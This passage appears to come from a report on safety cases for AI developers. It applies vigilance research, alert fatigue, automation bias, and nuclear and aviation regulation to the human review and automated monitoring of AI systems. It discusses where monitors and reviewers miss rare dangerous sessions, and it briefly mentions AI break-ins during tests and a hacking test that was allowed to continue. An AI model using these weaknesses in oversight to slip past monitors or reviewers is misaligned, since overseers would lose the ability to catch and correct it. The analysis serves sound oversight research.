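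Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways to reduce the misses, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done helped, but this also increased false alarms. An AI developer could do something similar by planting known bad transcripts among the real ones. Searching in pairs did not reduce misses, so developers may be wrong to count a second reviewer as a second safeguard.

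Unlike someone looking for tools in a picture, a person reviewing AI output may have to understand a long piece of code before seeing a flaw, and can ask a colleague or run a test. Staff at an AI company therefore may not miss exactly 30% of serious problems. The effect probably runs in the same direction, though, because serious problems in AI output are also rare. If one flagged session in 1,000 is truly dangerous and a reviewer reads 50 a day, the reviewer will see one dangerous session every four working weeks on average, and could conclude from all the others that skimming is safe.

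### Alert fatigue and automation bias

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop responding to alerts after too many false or trivial ones. Much of the evidence comes from hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and dangerous combinations of drugs. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings. Many of the overrides were probably correct, since the software often warns about harmless combinations. But a doctor who has correctly dismissed 30 warnings may dismiss the next one out of habit.

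This finding applies well to staff who handle alerts from an AI monitor, because they also have to judge quickly, most of their alerts are false, and other work is waiting. The developer can reduce alerts by making the monitor less sensitive, but the monitor will then miss more real problems.

Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output instead of checking it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in 1999 by having students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. These students missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to point out. Students without the aid missed 3% of the same events, though both groups had the same accurate gauges.

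Automation bias could be worse in reviews of AI-written work than it was among the students. The students could have caught every error by glancing at a gauge, but a code reviewer has to work out the right answer. If another AI system has already approved the code, the reviewer has to disagree with two AI systems to reject it. On the other hand, professional reviewers have more experience than students and may have to answer for what they approve. DeepMind's outside reviewers worried about automation bias too, but did not measure it.

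### Review at a company that doubled its output

The best recent evidence on workload comes from an ordinary software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which somebody normally reviews before it is merged. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year.

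| Measure | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share that at least one human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

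Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. The company's total number of pull requests increased by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers increased only by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. On these figures, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The median reviewer continued to write comments in about three reviews a month, but approved about twice as many pull requests without comment. The amount of careful reviewing seems to have stayed fairly constant while the amount of code grew substantially.

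#### Flat merge and revert rates

A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because that change caused trouble. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly over the period. Developers who submitted AI-written pull requests were also no more likely to follow them with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, but they warn that these measures miss many kinds of defect.

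The merge rate is weak evidence about the quality of review, because lenient reviewers would also keep it high. The share of pull requests that did not merge rose from 9% to 15%, perhaps because reviewers rejected more of them or authors abandoned more.

Revert rates reflect only the problems that somebody notices, and they are almost useless for tracking the rare, serious flaws that a safety case is concerned with. Suppose one pull request in 10,000 contained a serious security flaw, or about 20 in the whole study. If reviewers went from catching 80% of these flaws to catching 40%, they would miss 12 instead of 4. Even if developers later found and reverted all eight extra flaws, the revert rate would rise by only 0.004 percentage points.

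Some of the findings suggest that the reviewers who did look at AI-written code did not simply approve it. After the mandate, AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging.

The company sells customer-support software, and an AI developer may protect its most sensitive code better. But the developer probably faces the same growth in the volume of code to review. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a self-report survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8% of respondents reported more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 57.7% of respondents described the increase as moderate or significant.

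### How standards slip without a decision

The company that He and colleagues describe decided to let AI approve some code, but nobody had to decide that human reviewers should comment on a smaller share of it. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described how this happens in his 1997 paper *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*.

Rasmussen pictured everyday work as taking place in a space bounded by business failure, intolerable workload and unsafe operation. Managers push work away from business failure by cutting costs and delays, and staff push it away from intolerable workload by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both pressures move the work toward the limit of safe operation.

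The first two boundaries are easy to notice, because managers see the accounts and staff feel tired. The safety boundary is often invisible, especially in a system with several layers of protection. If a reviewer skims, the automated monitor may still catch the problem, so skimming has no visible consequences. Someone responsible for the monitor may take a shortcut for the same reason, trusting the reviewer to catch any problems. An accident happens when several layers are weak at once, and by then each shortcut has become normal practice.

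This undermines the common argument in safety cases that several imperfect safeguards are safe in combination. If three independent checks each miss 10% of problems, together they miss one in 1,000. If the staff behind each check relax because of the other two, and each check then misses 30%, together they miss 27 in 1,000, even if the checks remain independent.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a related process at NASA. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she studied the years before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had been damaging the rubber seals in the booster rockets since the second shuttle flight, in 1981, although the design allowed for no damage. Engineers studied the damage, concluded that the seals still had a margin of safety, and accepted it. When worse damage appeared, they judged it against what they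 had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

The people she studied had mostly followed NASA's rules. They filed the reports, held the reviews and recorded the waivers. For a safety case, then, following the procedure is not enough if the procedure lets staff reclassify a warning as normal. OpenAI's decision to let a hacking test continue after the June 27 alert could be an example of this, or it could have been a simple misjudgement. OpenAI's published account doesn't settle which.

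### Testing time and release deadlines

There is some direct evidence of deadline pressure at AI companies, mostly from journalists and former employees, and mostly about OpenAI. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to evaluate OpenAI's o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4 (The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025)). OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

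OpenAI's reply is reasonable but incomplete. Automation can run more tests in a week than people could once run in a month, but it speeds up only the tests somebody has already designed. People still need time to investigate an odd result or find a problem nobody expected.

In late September 2026, The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reported a clearer example. Months before the Hugging Face incident, two employees emailed top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The employees said the executives added no security measures and replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. A spokesperson told the newspaper that OpenAI takes such concerns seriously, has internal channels for them and has slowed some development, but needs to improve its security faster.

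The newspaper saw messages containing the warnings, which makes this stronger evidence than recollection alone, though it doesn't show that extra monitoring would have prevented the attack. It shows that people with authority received a warning and put the schedule first, apparently without anyone breaking a rule. A safety case could still truthfully state that OpenAI had a route for raising concerns and that staff used it.

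David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 model launches, resigned and published an essay about the company's culture. He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks necessary (The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*). He wants AI companies to add layers of protection so that inevitable human errors do not lead to disaster (People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*). OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

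OpenAI's pauses in 2026 support this reply, but they followed alarming test results or incidents. Robinson's complaint is about the ordinary weeks between launches, when nothing has forced the company to stop. He is one critic, though probably few people have seen as many launches from the inside. Anthropic's unvetted training environments show that the problem isn't confined to OpenAI.

### Automated monitors

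Developers can depend less on human attention by using software to monitor. Software doesn't become less attentive over a long shift, and it can read far more than any team. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for further break-ins, a simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. At one minute per transcript, that review alone would have taken one person more than 75 working years.

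A good monitor also makes it easier for staff to review the items it flags, because a larger share of them are real problems. The Next Web reported, for instance, that after Anthropic discovered its filters had not covered contractors' chats, automated screening left staff with only 92 transcripts to read.

However, auditing the sessions that the monitor lets through becomes harder. Suppose one session in 1,000 is dangerous and the monitor flags 95% of the dangerous ones. Only about one in 20,000 of the unflagged sessions is then dangerous. An auditor looking for the monitor's mistakes therefore faces a much more extreme rare-target problem, and also has to avoid assuming that the monitor was right.

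People also decide what the monitor covers, and Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed one because it left out some transcripts. People must also decide how far to trust the monitor. For the Opus 4 pilot report, Anthropic based its trust in the AI models that ran and scored its alignment tests mainly on dozens of hours of human review. Someone then has to read the results. Rep. Casar's office asked Anthropic who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing network logs from the misconfigured evaluations, and complained that the company's first response had not addressed whether anyone noticed unusual traffic.

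### Reputational and legal costs

Companies also have strong reasons to be careful. A serious incident can bring lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, and executives who expect such costs should be willing to pay for more reviewers and longer tests. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted expensive delays after the incidents of 2026.

This argument works better for decisions, such as an executive's choice to delay a release, than for attention, because a reviewer can't simply choose to notice everything. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewarding some targets more than others helped people find the rare ones, but frequency had the stronger effect when the two conflicted.

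A missed launch date hurts the developer that quarter and everyone sees it, while weak review may have no consequences for years, or ever if nobody discovers the lapse. Legal and reputational pressure is therefore likely to be strongest just after an incident and to fade during quiet periods, when reviewers are also most likely to relax. For that pressure to work in quiet periods, managers have to turn it into rules for daily work, such as a limit on how many alerts one person handles, and keep to those rules when a launch is late.

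## How nuclear safety cases argue for the operating organization

British nuclear operators have to write safety rules for daily work and show an outside inspector that they follow them. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses each nuclear site and attaches 36 standard conditions to every licence, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026). Breaking a condition is a criminal offence. Many conditions concern whether the operator follows its own procedures, so a safety case can't just assume that it does.

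Inspectors use ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), which is mostly guidance, not law, to help them judge safety cases. ONR consulted on a shorter edition from July to September 2026 and plans to publish the final text by the end of the year (ONR, 2026). The consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), warns that producing a safety case does not by itself make an installation safe, because the operator also has to do what the case requires. ONR therefore expects the case to explain how the operator will do this, including the procedures, supervision and training involved.

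Even in the nuclear industry, safety cases can stop being useful to the people who run the plant, and a case that only the regulator reads is poor evidence of what staff do. In ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), a senior official said that new guidance should help operators return their cases to their original purpose as a practical tool.

### Licence conditions as claims about staff

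Most of the conditions set a goal and let the operator decide how to meet it, as ONR explains in its guidance for inspectors. A typical condition requires the operator to "make and implement" adequate arrangements. An operator can therefore break it by having a poor procedure or by ignoring a good one. Inspectors check both the procedure and whether the operator follows it. By this standard, the one-month promise in Clymer and colleagues' sketch is incomplete, because it sets out a procedure without evidence that the developer will follow it.

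A hypothetical safety case might rely on control-room staff opening a backup cooling valve within an hour of an alarm. The table uses some of the conditions, most of them listed in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), to break the claim "staff will open the valve" into smaller claims. The evidence is illustrative.

| Licence condition | Claim about the valve | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|
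| 10, training | Staff know how to open it | Assessment records, and an exercise that the inspector watches |
| 23, operating rules | The plant stays within limits that leave an hour to act | Plant data compared with the limits |
| 24, operating instructions | A written instruction explains when and how to open it | The instruction, tried out by the people who use it |
| 26, control and supervision | A qualified person supervises the work | Appointment records, rotas and observed work |
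| 28, maintenance and testing | The valve opens when somebody operates it | Test results and overdue tests |
| 36, organizational capability | Enough competent people are always available | The list of required posts compared with the people in them |

ONR also expects the operator to analyse each task that matters to safety and show that people can finish it in the time available. For the valve, the analyst would work out how long staff need to notice the alarm, identify the fault, find the instruction and reach the controls. The operator should also demonstrate that the workload is achievable. It should do this before bringing radioactive material into the plant, where practicable, and check the workload again in periodic safety reviews and emergency exercises.

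An exercise is better evidence than a training certificate because it covers the whole task under fairly realistic conditions. Routine records are better evidence than an exercise that staff follow procedures, since they show whether staff completed tests on time and kept within operating limits when nobody was observing them. ONR's inspection guide for condition 26 covers pre-job briefings, in which a crew talks through a task before starting. An inspector can sit in on a briefing and then check whether the crew does the work as agreed.

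### The nuclear baseline

Condition 36 requires the operator to maintain adequate financial and human resources and to control any organizational change that might affect safety. To show that it has the right people, the operator keeps a nuclear baseline. ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* defines this as the operator's means of demonstrating that its structure, staffing and competences are, and remain, suitable for managing nuclear safety. In practice, the operator identifies the work that safety requires, the posts responsible for it, and the competences and number of people each post needs. It then compares these needs with the people it employs.

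A control-room post that must be filled at all times needs cover for 8,760 hours a year. If each person can work 1,600 of those hours after leave and training, the post needs about 5.5 people, so the baseline would probably require six. If one leaves, the remaining five can cover 8,000 hours. The other 760 hours, about 9% of the year, will go uncovered unless the operator uses overtime or finds a qualified replacement. By checking its staffing against the baseline, the operator can see this shortfall as soon as the person resigns, before anyone misses an alarm.

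ONR also expects operators to have succession plans, especially where only one person has the necessary expertise, and to allow for sudden resignations as well as retirements. Where contractors do the work, the operator must keep enough knowledge in-house to specify what it needs and judge whether the contractor delivered it. The industry calls this being an "intelligent customer". Developers whose contractor built a test environment with an open internet connection lacked this kind of control.

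Operators also start from the baseline when they judge a proposed reorganization. They classify the change by how much it could affect safety, and more significant changes need a fuller justification. If a company wants to merge two maintenance teams, for example, it has to identify every baseline duty they perform, show who will take over each one, and check that those people will have the time and competence. It can keep the old structure until the replacements finish training. For large or complex changes, ONR's guidance provides for a strategy paper and separate documents on managing the change. If the company later finds that nobody is reading an alarm log, it will have a record of who was supposed to take over that task.

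The regulator looks at these arrangements early. In *NNB GenCo Licence Condition 36* (2012), ONR assessed one company's arrangements as part of licensing two reactors at Hinkley Point C, long before either could run. The Safety Directors' Forum, an industry group, describes a lack of organizational capability as a common theme in major accidents, including Bhopal and Fukushima, in its *Organisational Capability Working Group*.

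A full baseline is evidence that staff are competent, but it doesn't show that they will follow procedures. Six qualified people can all ignore the same instruction, and a manager can put pressure on all of them.

### Leadership and internal challenge

Evidence about managers is harder to collect. The 2014 principles on leadership and management cover leadership, capability, decision-making and learning. Under them, ONR expects directors to recognise and resolve conflicts between safety and production, and to make sure rewards encourage safe behaviour. Managers should not delay safety decisions unnecessarily for commercial reasons, and staff should have the power to make those decisions in time.

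An inspector can check some of this directly. The inspector can read a plant manager's contract to see whether the manager's bonus depends on electricity output and falls when the reactor shuts down. Decision records may show whether managers postponed repairs to avoid a shutdown. Leadership is less tangible, so ONR breaks it into behaviours an inspector can look for, such as speaking about safety, maintaining standards and involving others. Observing these behaviours is useful, but they are easier to stage than contracts or records, because a director can talk about safety throughout an inspector's visit and cut the maintenance budget the following week.

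ONR also expects operators to build "active challenge" into important decisions, meaning that somebody has the job of looking for ways the decision could go wrong. This expectation covers both engineering and management decisions, including those made by the board. The challenge should not come only from independent reviewers, since they usually see a proposal after others have invested time in it.

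Independent review is nevertheless a separate requirement. Condition 13 requires every licensee to have a nuclear safety committee that advises it on important safety matters and includes at least one member independent of its operations. The committee can't veto a decision, but a licensee that intends to reject its advice must notify the regulator and give its reasons. These notices give the regulator evidence of how the licensee responds to inconvenient safety advice.

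That record could still be misleading, because a company with no rejected advice may have either excellent managers or a committee that has learned not to object. An inspector would have to read the committee's minutes to tell the difference. ONR similarly says that an absence of accidents does not necessarily show that an operator is controlling its risks, so the operator should study near misses as well.

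### Human reliability analysis

A nuclear safety case has to allow for mistakes by even competent, conscientious people. Human reliability analysis is a family of methods for estimating how likely people are to fail at a defined task under stated conditions. Analysts combine these estimates with equipment failure rates in a probabilistic safety analysis to estimate how often accidents will happen.

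ONR expects the analysis to cover responses to alarms, maintenance mistakes that disable safety equipment, actions that help to start a fault, and long-term recovery after a severe accident. Operators should also consider how engineers, managers and directors affect safety, even if they never touch the controls. Analysts can estimate the probabilities from operating experience or with a recognised method, but they have to explain why their choice suits the task and allow for uncertainty.

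#### HEART

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, or HEART, is a method that the British researcher Jeremy Williams developed in the 1980s. The analyst chooses the closest match from a short list of generic tasks, each with a nominal error rate, and then adjusts that rate for adverse conditions:

*P* = *P*₀ × ∏[(*E* − 1) × *A* + 1]

*P*₀ is the nominal error rate, and *E* is the most that a given condition can multiply it by. *A* is the analyst's judgement, from 0 to 1, of how much of that maximum effect applies. The symbol ∏ means multiplying together the factors for all the conditions.

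Suppose an operator follows a procedure, with some checking, to switch a cooling system into a different state. HEART's nominal error rate for this kind of task is 0.003. A shortage of time to detect and correct errors can multiply this rate by up to 11. If the analyst judges that 0.4 of the full effect applies, the multiplier is (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5. The estimated chance of error is therefore 0.003 × 5 = 0.015, or about one in 67.

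The estimate depends heavily on the analyst's judgement. A colleague who thought that 0.8 of the effect applied would get a factor of 9 and a 0.027 chance of error. But the method also shows what the operator could fix. If better instruments gave staff enough time, the estimate would return to 0.003. The operator can then test in a simulator whether staff have enough time.

#### THERP and repeated checks

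Two people checking the same thing tend to miss the same errors. They may have had the same training, be looking at the same confusing display, or trust each other. Safety cases often overlook this problem, but the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), an American method from Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 handbook, includes a rule for it.

If two independent checks each miss 1% of errors, both miss the same error 0.01% of the time. THERP has five levels of dependence, and the analyst picks one by considering, for example, whether the same people do both checks and how close together the checks are. At moderate dependence, if the second check would fail with probability *N* on its own, its chance of failing after the first has failed is (1 + 6*N*)/7. With *N* = 0.01, that is about 15%. Both checks then fail with probability 0.01 × 0.15, or about 0.15%, which is about 15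 times the figure for independent checks.

| Dependence between the checks | Chance that the second fails after the first has | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1% | 0.01% |
| Low | 6% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | 15% | 0.15% |
| High | 50.5% | 0.5% |
| Complete | 100% | 1% |

At moderate dependence, the formula never gives less than one in seven, so the second check can reduce the failure rate by at most a factor of seven, however careful the second person is. To reduce it further, the operator has to make the checks less alike, for instance by having a different team use a different instrument. ONR expects analysts to model such dependence explicitly and to avoid unrealistically low error rates, whether for one action or for several combined. The draft edition extends this to dependence between people and machines.

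### Engineered protection in place of human action

The error rates in these examples are too high for the most serious hazards. A fault that occurs once every ten years might be allowed to cause an accident no more than once in 100,000 years. For comparison, ONR's draft uses one in 100,000 per year as the upper limit of tolerable risk for accidents that kill 100 or more people, and that limit applies to all the faults on a site combined.

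If the only protection is an operator with an error rate of 0.015, the accident happens 0.0015 times a year, which is 150 times too often. With a second operator who has the same error rate and moderate dependence on the first, it still happens 23 times too often. Better training might help, but it would have to cut the first operator's error rate to 0.0001.

An automatic system that fails once in 2,000 demands reduces the accident rate much further, to five times the limit. Adding one operator as backup reduces the rate to less than a tenth of the limit, provided that the system's failure doesn't make the operator more likely to fail. The case would still meet the limit if the operator failed one time in five, so the argument no longer depends on a precise estimate of human performance.

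ONR prefers passive protection, such as a shielding wall that works without power or control, then systems that start automatically, then engineered systems that somebody has to start. Administrative measures, such as an instruction to keep a door locked, rank lower. Operators can combine several kinds of measure, so the ranking does not mean that automation should replace people altogether.

For power reactors, staff should not have to intervene for about 30 minutes after a safety system starts. The draft counts the 30 minutes from the fault itself and allows exceptions that the operator can justify. The delay gives staff time to work out what is happening while the machinery keeps the reactor safe. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts differs because the activity that triggered the alert can continue in the meantime.

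The design should also let staff start a safety action but prevent them from cancelling a correct one. This partly addresses the problem of adherence, because a manager who wants to keep the reactor running can't simply tell the control room to override a correct shutdown.

But people still have to maintain the automatic system. A technician who sets the same wrong trip level on two supposedly independent channels can disable both, and the error may go unnoticed until the next fault. The draft lists maintenance errors among the common causes that can defeat duplicate equipment. The safety case therefore has to state how much equipment may be out of service at once, and the operator should strictly control changes to safety settings. Automation shifts much of the reliance on staff from control room operators during an emergency to maintenance workers on an ordinary day, when there is more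 time to check the work.

### How far to trust the estimates

The strongest test of these methods was the International HRA Empirical Study, which used a control-room simulator in Halden, Norway. More than a dozen teams of analysts predicted how 14 crews of licensed operators would perform in simulated emergencies, without knowing the results. Researchers then compared the predictions with what the crews had done. For some actions, the teams' estimates differed by more than a factor of ten. Most teams used different methods, so the study could not fully separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analyst. In a later American study, several teams used the same method, and their results also varied.

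These differences make 0.015 a much rougher estimate of the risk than it looks. The analysis is still useful because the analysts had to work out what could go wrong and why, and an operator can act on that even if the probability is wrong by a factor of five. A cautious safety case would still meet its limit with every human error rate multiplied by ten, as the case with the automatic system does.

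Organizational factors are a more serious weakness. HEART includes some, but with small effects. Low morale can multiply an error rate by at most 1.2, and a conflict between immediate and long-term objectives by at most 2.5. These multipliers may be reasonable for somebody operating a valve, but they don't describe a management decision to postpone an inspection for a year, which can disable several safeguards at once. Researchers have proposed ways to include such decisions in probabilistic analyses since the 1990s, but none has become standard.

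ONR's draft expects operators to update their analyses when the organization changes. An analyst can revise the error rates to reflect new staffing levels or procedures, but has no comparably good way to calculate the effect of a chief executive who cares more about output. Nuclear operators and regulators therefore rely on the baseline, inspections and internal challenge for evidence about management, and use error rates mainly for defined tasks.

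### Davis-Besse and the American approach

The United States relies more on detailed rules than Britain does. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) examines and licenses individual reactor operators, whereas a British company appoints its own staff under its licence conditions. American rules set a minimum number of licensed operators per shift and limit most safety staff to 16 working hours in any 24 and 72 in any seven days. In its draft, ONR asks companies to manage fatigue but sets no such limits. American companies submit a safety analysis report and follow technical specifications, which state how long important equipment may be out of service before the reactor must shut down. They also use human reliability analysis but, unlike British companies, don't have to produce a single overall safety argument.

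An inspector can check a 72-hour limit in a few minutes, while judging whether a company's own arrangements are adequate takes expertise and leaves more room for argument. But a British operator has to explain why its arrangements are good enough for its particular plant, which may expose a hazard that no rule covers. Under either approach, operators still face pressure to keep the plant running.

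That pressure nearly caused a serious accident at Davis-Besse, a licensed plant in Ohio. Reactor water containing boric acid was leaking through cracked nozzles on top of the reactor vessel. During a shutdown in 2000, staff found rust-coloured deposits on the vessel head but restarted the reactor without removing them all. Rust also clogged air filters inside the building, and staff eventually had to change some of them every other day. For about a decade, the company had put off a modification that would have made the head easier to inspect and clean.

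In August 2001, after nozzle cracks appeared at other plants, the NRC asked operators to show that their nozzles were safe or inspect them by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but then accepted a compromise shutdown date of February 16. They relied partly on a risk estimate that covered nozzle cracks but not corrosion of the vessel head.

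The following month, workers found that acid had eaten a hole through about 15 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about one centimetre thick still held back the reactor's high-pressure water there. The lining did not break, and no accident followed. After its own investigation, FirstEnergy blamed a management focus on production and doing the minimum to meet regulatory requirements. The NRC's inspector general found that the regulator had also given weight to what an early shutdown would cost the company.

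The plant had licensed operators, written procedures and a programme for dealing with boric acid leaks. The NRC asked the right question about the nozzles, but FirstEnergy gave misleading answers about past inspections. In 2006 the company admitted that its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC and agreed to pay $28 million. Evidence about an organization is weak if it comes only from managers who would lose money by giving a different answer.

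The Davis-Besse plant didn't have a British safety case, so what happened there doesn't show that one would have failed. But the company could have deceived ONR in the same way if inspectors had accepted its account without looking at the vessel head or the maintenance records. In its draft, ONR tells inspectors to be wary when an operator repeatedly extends a period of increased risk because it has not finished the necessary work.

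The reactor stayed shut for two years. Before allowing it to restart in March 2004, the NRC examined the company's management and safety culture as well as the new vessel head. It then required annual outside assessments for five years, covering operations, engineering, safety culture and how staff handled reported problems.

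## How aviation argues for organizational reliability

Davis-Besse had a yearly outside assessment, but a large airline can check its crews much more often because its aircraft record how pilots fly on almost every trip. Regulators expect airlines to analyse these recordings, so the industry knows roughly how often crews follow certain rules.

### Safety cases and approvals

Air traffic services and military flying use safety cases. Under European Union rules, an air traffic service provider that wants to change its equipment or working methods must give a complete, documented argument that the service will meet its safety criteria and keep meeting them. Whether it does so depends on what staff do after the change, so the provider can't rely only on tests of the new equipment.

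Manufacturers of civil airliners get a type certificate from the regulator by showing that a design complies with detailed airworthiness rules. They don't have to write a single overall safety argument. The certificate covers only the design, so the company that builds the aircraft needs a production approval, the airline needs an operating certificate, and repair companies need a maintenance approval. European rules also require approval of the organization that designs the aircraft. Regulators use these approvals to deal with staff conduct, much as ONR uses licence conditions.

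*In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains that Boeing's production certificate requires the company to have a quality system covering, among other things, manufacturing, suppliers, internal audits and faulty products that leave the factory. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, approves the manual for this system and audits Boeing against it.

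### The safety management system

Most of these organizations also need a safety management system. The international standard is Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty under which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets rules for civil flying. The table shows what Annex 19 requires for each of the system's four components, with invented examples of the evidence each component could give an air traffic control unit.

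| Component | What the organization has to do | Evidence a unit could use in its safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Set safety objectives and name one accountable executive who answers for the system | Budget decisions showing that the executive paid for the controllers the unit needed |
| Risk management | Find hazards, assess them and control them | A list of hazards with the date on which staff dealt with each one |
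| Assurance | Monitor safety, manage changes and correct weaknesses | Counts of aircraft that came too close together, and repeat audits after each correction |
| Promotion | Train staff and share safety information | Competence checks, and changes that followed from staff reports |

American rules require the accountable executive to control the organization's money and staff. An executive who receives a warning can therefore pay for a repair or stop the work.

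EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization, distinguishes a project safety case, which covers a change, from a unit safety case, which covers a unit's everyday service. A unit safety case can't rest only on the design of the procedures, because it makes a claim about a service that people are already providing. If a unit claims that its controllers keep aircraft at least three nautical miles apart, a manual stating the rule is weak evidence, like the one-month policy in Clymer and colleagues' sketch. Radar recordings are much better, since software can search them for every occasion when two aircraft came closer than that.

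The recordings also let the unit check whether staff report their own mistakes. In a hypothetical example, the software finds 40 such occasions in each of two years, and controllers report 30 of them in the first year and 20 in the second. Reporting has become worse, but a manager who saw only the reports might think that safety had improved. Any organization with an independent count can make the same comparison.

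#### The extension to manufacturers

For years the FAA required safety management systems only from airlines. In April 2024 it extended the requirement to charter and commuter operators, air tour companies and certain manufacturers, according to its *SMS for Design and Manufacturing Organizations*. The rule took effect on May 28, 2024, more than ten years after Annex 19 did. Boeing and most of the other organizations have 36 months, until 2027, to comply.

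*FAA 14 CFR Part 5 Overview* (Alberts, 2024) lists the manufacturers that the rule covers, mainly companies that hold both the type certificate and the production certificate for the same aircraft, engine or propeller. Suppliers that only make parts under another company's certificate are not on the list, so the certificate holder has to manage the risk from them. The FAA's *Significant Part 5 Changes* adds that the safety policy must now include a code of ethics. An inspector can easily confirm that a company has such a code, but would need other evidence to tell whether managers follow it.

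### How airlines measure adherence

Airlines and regulators learn about departures from procedure partly through reports from the people involved. In the European Union and Britain, the law requires pilots, controllers, engineers and others to report certain serious events within 72 hours. Confidential schemes collect reports of less serious ones. In the United States, NASA runs such a scheme for the FAA and removes names from the reports, and the FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it in time. These protections make people more willing to admit mistakes, but people can't report mistakes they didn't notice.

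Flight-data monitoring doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report. International standards require airlines to analyse recorded data from their larger aircraft, and an analyst can search thousands of flights for any in which the aircraft was too fast at a given height. The data show what the aircraft did but not why. The crew may have misread an instrument, or an air traffic controller may have asked them to keep their speed up.

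To learn the reasons, some airlines put trained observers in the cockpit on ordinary flights, in a programme called a line operations safety audit. The observers record errors and how the crew handled them, but they leave out names and do not report anyone for discipline. Crews may behave better than usual because they know somebody is watching. An airline can check for this by comparing recorded data from observed and unobserved flights.

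### Go-arounds after unstable approaches

A landing approach is unstable if, below a set height, the aircraft is still too fast, too high or not ready to land, for example. Airlines generally require the crew to go around, which means climbing away and trying again. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a study for the Flight Safety Foundation, reported that crews do this in only about 3% of unstable approaches.

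The background data in their report support this figure, within a narrow range. Between 3.5% and 4% of approaches are unstable, and 95–97% of those crews continue to land, so between 3% and 5% go around. At rates of 4% and 97%, about 400 of every 10,000 approaches are unstable, and 388 of those end in a landing and 12 in a go-around. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) and Smith, Jameson and Curtis's *Inspiring the Decision to Go Around* (2013) give almost the same numbers, but both come from the same project, so they don't confirm the figure independently. Much of the underlying data dates from 2011 or earlier, and today's rate at a particular airline could be quite different.

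Even with these caveats, a safety case that assumed 95% adherence to this rule would have greatly underestimated unstable landings, predicting 20 in 10,000 approaches when the true number was about 388. These crews broke the rule even though they had licences and regular training, many of them knew that the airline would analyse the flight, and their own lives were at risk.

An airline could also truthfully report 96% compliance for the same flights, since crews broke the policy in 388 of 10,000 approaches. But nearly all of the compliant approaches were stable, so the crews didn't have to do anything difficult to comply. A reviewer who wants to know whether people will follow a rule needs the compliance rate for the occasions when the rule required them to change what they were doing.

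The 3% figure covers one rule and doesn't mean that pilots ignore most rules. This rule applies when the crew are about to land, and following it takes extra time and fuel. Crews who break it almost always land normally, so they learn from experience that they can continue, a process close to the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA. A developer's promise to withdraw a popular model is similar, because staff would rarely need to act on the promise and withdrawing the model would be expensive.

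#### Whether the crews were wrong

Blajev and Curtis drew on a survey of 2,340 pilots to find out why crews continue unstable approaches. The pilots did not think the criteria for a go-around were realistic, and they had little awareness of the risk of continuing. Managers were generally doing little about the problem, but the evidence for this is weaker because only 128 managers gave usable answers. The researchers took the low response as a sign of disengagement, though some managers may have been busy.

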